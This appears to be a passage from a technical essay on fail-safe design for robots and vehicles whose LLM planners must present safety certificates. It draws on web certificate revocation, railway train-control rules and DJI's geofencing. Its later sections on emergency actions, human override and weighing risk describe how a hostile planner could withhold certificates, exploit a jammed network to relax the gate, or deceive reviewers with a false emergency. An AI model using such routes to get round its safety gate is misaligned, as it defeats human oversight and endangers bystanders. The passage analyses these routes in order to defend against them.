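Issuers are also shortening the life of web certificates. Let's Encrypt is cutting its standard certificate lifetime from 90 days to 45 and has offered six-day certificates since January 2026, according to Let's Encrypt Community's *CRL still included in 6-day certificates*. Langley had argued for certificates that last only a few days, because an issuer could then revoke one by not renewing it, and a six-hour outage would not matter. But according to APNIC's review, attackers now need only minutes, so 45 days is hardly better than 90.

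A stored list of revoked certificates and a short-lived certificate both let the browser use information it already holds instead of making an online check that an attacker can block. A proof-gated device's stored backup serves the same purpose. Failing open is more dangerous in a robot than in a browser, however. A browser that accepts a revoked certificate may expose a password, but a fail-open robot would let anyone with a radio jammer switch off its safety check.

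### Emergency actions approved in advance

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate for robots whose plans come from a large language model. It works much like a proof gate but checks signed authorisation instead of a proof. When the check fails, the gate blocks all ordinary mission actions, whether the cause is an invalid signature, an expired mission, out-of-date information about the robot's state or an error in the checker. It then returns a reason and may request a newly signed mission.

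A separate policy approves a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that the controller must not execute the planner's raw command if the gate's software crashes.

The emergency policy has "narrow state guards", which are conditions the robot's state must meet before an action may run. The failure policy does not specify these conditions, but every action on the list can do harm in the wrong state. The guards in this table are examples.

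| Action | When it helps | When it does harm | Possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Somebody steps in front of a wheeled robot | The robot is lifting a patient | The robot can hold its position safely |
| Release force | The gripper has closed on a hand | The gripper is holding a crate over somebody's head | The load is resting on a surface |
| Return to a marked position | The robot is blocking a fire exit | Somebody is lying against its wheels | No recent collision, and a clear path |
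| Ask for help | The robot is standing still | The robot does nothing else while it tips over | The robot is stable while it waits |

Write G_a for the set of states in which the guard permits action a. Engineers have to prove that a keeps the machine safe from every state in G_a. They also have to prove that some action is available in every state the machine can reach:

X_reach ⊆ G_stop ∪ G_release ∪ G_return ∪ ...

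Narrower guards make it easier to prove each action safe but harder to cover every state. Suppose the gripper has trapped somebody's hand while holding a crate at head height. The guard forbids release because the crate would fall, and stopping leaves the hand trapped. The designer has to add another action, such as lowering the crate to the floor before opening the gripper. The guards should also depend on simple sensors, such as a force gauge in the robot's wrist, because whatever blocked the certificate may also have disabled the cameras.

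A hostile planner can trigger an emergency action by withholding a certificate, so each action must be acceptable whenever its guard permits it, however often it runs. For example, if "unlock the door" were an emergency action, the planner could unlock the door by sending no certificate.

### Restricted operation on American railways

Positive train control (PTC), used on nearly 59,000 route miles (95,000 km) of American railroad, automatically stops trains before they collide, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a wrongly set switch. If PTC fails after a train has left its first terminal, the US federal regulation *PTC system use and failures* (eCFR) lets the train continue under speed limits that depend on the remaining signals and the cargo.

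| Signals still in use | Passenger train | Freight train with cargo poisonous to inhale | Other freight train |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| Signals showing whether the track ahead is occupied | 59 mph (95 km/h) | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 49 mph (79 km/h) |
| Signals in the cab, with automatic train control | 79 mph (127 km/h) | 79 mph (127 km/h) | 79 mph (127 km/h) |

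The crew must report the failure as soon as it is safe and practicable. If the onboard equipment is at fault, the train may go no farther than the next designated place for repair or exchange.

The speed limits fall as a train loses protection. They are also lower on lines without automatic train control when a crash could release poison. A train at 30 mph has 56% of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph.

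The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2014) gives the regulator's reasons for letting trains continue after PTC fails. On most lines, signals and dispatchers tell trains when to move, and PTC adds protection. Frequent failures could also cut the railways' capacity sharply, though the regulator called the industry's figures somewhat speculative. An older rule required dispatchers to keep a section of track clear ahead of each affected train. The regulator dropped this rule for most lines because managing so many clear sections could make the disruption worse. It kept the speed limits, although the railways had asked to run freight at full speed wherever signals still worked.

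The requirement remains on lines where PTC is the only way of delivering mandatory instructions to trains. A train there must travel at restricted speed until the track ahead is reserved for it. On American railways, restricted speed is at most 20 mph (32 km/h) and slow enough for the train to stop within half the distance the crew can see. Halving the distance leaves room for an oncoming train to stop too. Under the half-distance rule alone, a car with 20 m of visible road that brakes at 6 m/s² could drive at about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

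Those railway lines are the closest match to a proof-gated device because the system that failed was also the one that gave permission. But the train still has a crew watching the track. A driverless machine that only slows down has no such backup, so its restricted mode needs its own verified controller and sensors.

The permission to continue does not apply to every train without PTC. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed new rules because the existing ones did not adequately cover systems that fail to start or that railways temporarily switch off for repairs. A train still at its terminal is already in a safe state, so the case for letting it leave without protection is weaker.

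### Human override and DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 the Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofencing, software that stopped its drones from flying in places such as airports and prisons. To fly there, a pilot had to get the drone unlocked. On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing these blocks in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not prevent the flight (DJI, 2025).

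DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible and had never made geofencing compulsory. Its map did not always match that of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, so a pilot could get instant clearance from the FAA and still have to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for a manual review. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports waits of hours or days. DJI considered such delays unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. Colorado's *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* gives agencies a model letter to put on official letterhead for their applications.

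DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, told The Verge that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", DroneXL (2025) reported. His predecessor, Brendan Schulman, disagreed with the change. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. He was especially concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget added that pilots of drones under 250 g can switch off the drone's identification signal, which makes rules harder to enforce after the fact. Days before the change, a DJI drone of that size damaged an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles.

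Welsh and Schulman could both be right, because a block that a determined pilot can get around may still stop a careless one. DJI said there was no evidence that a similar change in Europe had increased risk, but gave no figures. The Los Angeles collision happened while the blocks were still in place, so it does not show that removing them was dangerous. DJI extended the change to its remaining markets from November 2025 and planned to close the unlocking service by early 2026.

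Like a proof-gated device, DJI's old system blocked flights without permission, though a licence is not a proof of safety. Grounding a drone is usually harmless, but not when the drone is needed to find a missing person. The slow override made refusals harmful in such cases, and DJI eventually removed both the delay and the system's permission requirement.

Response time limits human override much more when the machine is moving, because nobody can take in the scene and decide within the car's 1.4 seconds. A vehicle should therefore reach a stable state before it requests an override, so that its safety does not depend on how quickly someone responds.

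People also stop paying attention when most alarms are false. Suppose that 9.1% of the unproved commands sent to a reviewer are unsafe. An alert reviewer blocks 90% of the unsafe commands and 5% of the safe ones, so among the commands that get approval, the unsafe share is

(0.091 × 0.1) / (0.091 × 0.1 + 0.909 × 0.95) ≈ 1.0%

If a tired reviewer blocks only half of the unsafe commands, the share rises to about 5%. A reviewer who approves everything is right ten times out of eleven, so approval easily becomes a habit. Reviewers should see only the few requests that matter, along with the reason the check failed and the risk of waiting.

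An override is also a new target, because whoever controls it no longer needs to fool the checker. If 70 people can each approve commands, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing their login details to an attacker, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 51%

If two people must approve, the chance that an attacker has enough stolen logins falls to about 16%, but approval takes longer. A hostile planner could still deceive both people with the same false account of an emergency.

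An override that can only make the machine safer needs less protection against misuse. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allowed railways to integrate train control with a locomotive's electronics only if a manual override could still bring the locomotive to a safe stop. Misusing such an override could delay the train but not send it through a red signal.

### Weighing action against stopping

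Let p be the probability that an unproved command is unsafe, H the harm it does if it is, and S the harm of stopping. Stopping costs S every time, whereas acting does harm only if the command is unsafe. Acting is better on average if

pH < S, or H/S < 1/p

At the earlier figure of 9.1%, acting is better only if an unsafe act would do less than about 11 times as much harm as stopping. The earlier threshold of about ten counted only the harm of needless refusals. The threshold changes with the information the device has.

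| What the device knows | p | Acting is better if H is less than |
|---|---|---|
| A network failure would have blocked any answer | 0.1% | 1,000 × S |
| No certificate came, for unknown reasons | 4.8% | 21 × S |
| The prover searched and found no proof | 9.1% | 11 × S |
| The prover found a counterexample | Nearly 100%, if the model is right | About S |

Suppose an unsafe lane change would cause 50 units of harm, and braking to a halt in the present lane would cause 1 unit on average. After a failed proof search, the expected harm from making the unproved lane change is about 4.5 units, so the car should stop. But suppose a reactor has lost its other cooling, and leaving a valve shut would cause 1,000 units of harm while opening it wrongly would cause 50. The controller should then open the valve even if the command is probably unsafe.

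These estimates are hard to make in the second or two before a car has to brake. Engineers can do better by comparing the harms in advance for each kind of command and state, and putting the clear cases on the list of emergency actions.

A proved fallback removes the forced choice between an uncertified act and a harmful stop. The car can keep to its lane and slow down gently under its stored backup. Suppose that this causes 0.05 units of harm, mostly delay, compared with 1 unit for an abrupt halt. Changing lanes is then better only if

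H < 0.05 / 0.091 ≈ 0.55

An unsafe lane change would have to do about half as much harm as the abrupt halt, which is rarely true in traffic. Comparing the harms therefore matters mainly when no proved fallback exists or when the fallback's proof no longer applies, such as after a collision.

The 9% figure does not apply to a hostile planner, which can also wait for a moment when stopping is costly. Suppose that a planner has a 1% chance of being hostile, and that its worst command would do 1,000 times the harm of a stop. The expected harm from letting it act is then at least

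0.01 × 1,000 × S = 10S

so stopping is better even if the other 99% of planners never make a mistake.

An attacker can exploit the table as well. The gate would be most permissive during a network failure, when it would allow up to 1,000 times the harm of a stop. A hostile planner whose accomplice jammed the network could get commands approved that the prover would have rejected. The browsers that accepted certificates when no answer came had the same weakness. A device that may face such an attack should never treat a missing answer as a reason to relax the rule.

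### Conditions for returning to normal operation

A device that has fallen back needs a rule for resuming, and the rule should depend on the cause.

| Cause of the fallback | What the device needs before it resumes |
|---|---|
| Certificates were late or lost | Several valid certificates in a row |
| The prover found no proof | A certificate for a different command, or for the same one in a changed scene |
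| A key expired | A valid key and a clock it can trust |
| A component failed | A diagnosis and a repair |
| Somebody may have tampered with it | An inspection and new keys |
| It hit something | Evidence that nobody is under or against it, and a person's permission |

In every case, the next certificate has to describe the machine's present state and include a new backup.

Waiting for several certificates in a row prevents the device from switching back and forth between its fallback and normal operation. At ten certificates a second, requiring ten in a row adds one second if none is lost. On a link that loses 1% of certificates, the first ten all arrive about 90% of the time. On a link that loses half, all ten arrive about once in 1,000 attempts, so the device stays in its fallback until the link improves. Meanwhile, the device still checks each backup as it arrives and can use it to extend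 the fallback safely.

A fault still needs investigation and repair after a successful restart. The American train rule requires the railway to find the cause and repair the component without undue delay. If a web certificate's key may have been stolen, the issuer has to create a new certificate, preferably with a new key. The issuer could technically remove the old certificate from its list of revocations, but APNIC's review calls this "a truly terrible idea". A proof-gated device that has revoked a prover's key should likewise never accept that key again.

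When a person releases the device from its fallback, the release should only let the gate check new commands. The first movement still needs a certificate, unless it is one of the emergency actions. Any override should expire automatically after a set time or distance, just as a train's permission to run with faulty onboard equipment ends at the next repair point. If someone had to remember to end the override, the device could keep acting without certificates long after the prover had recovered.
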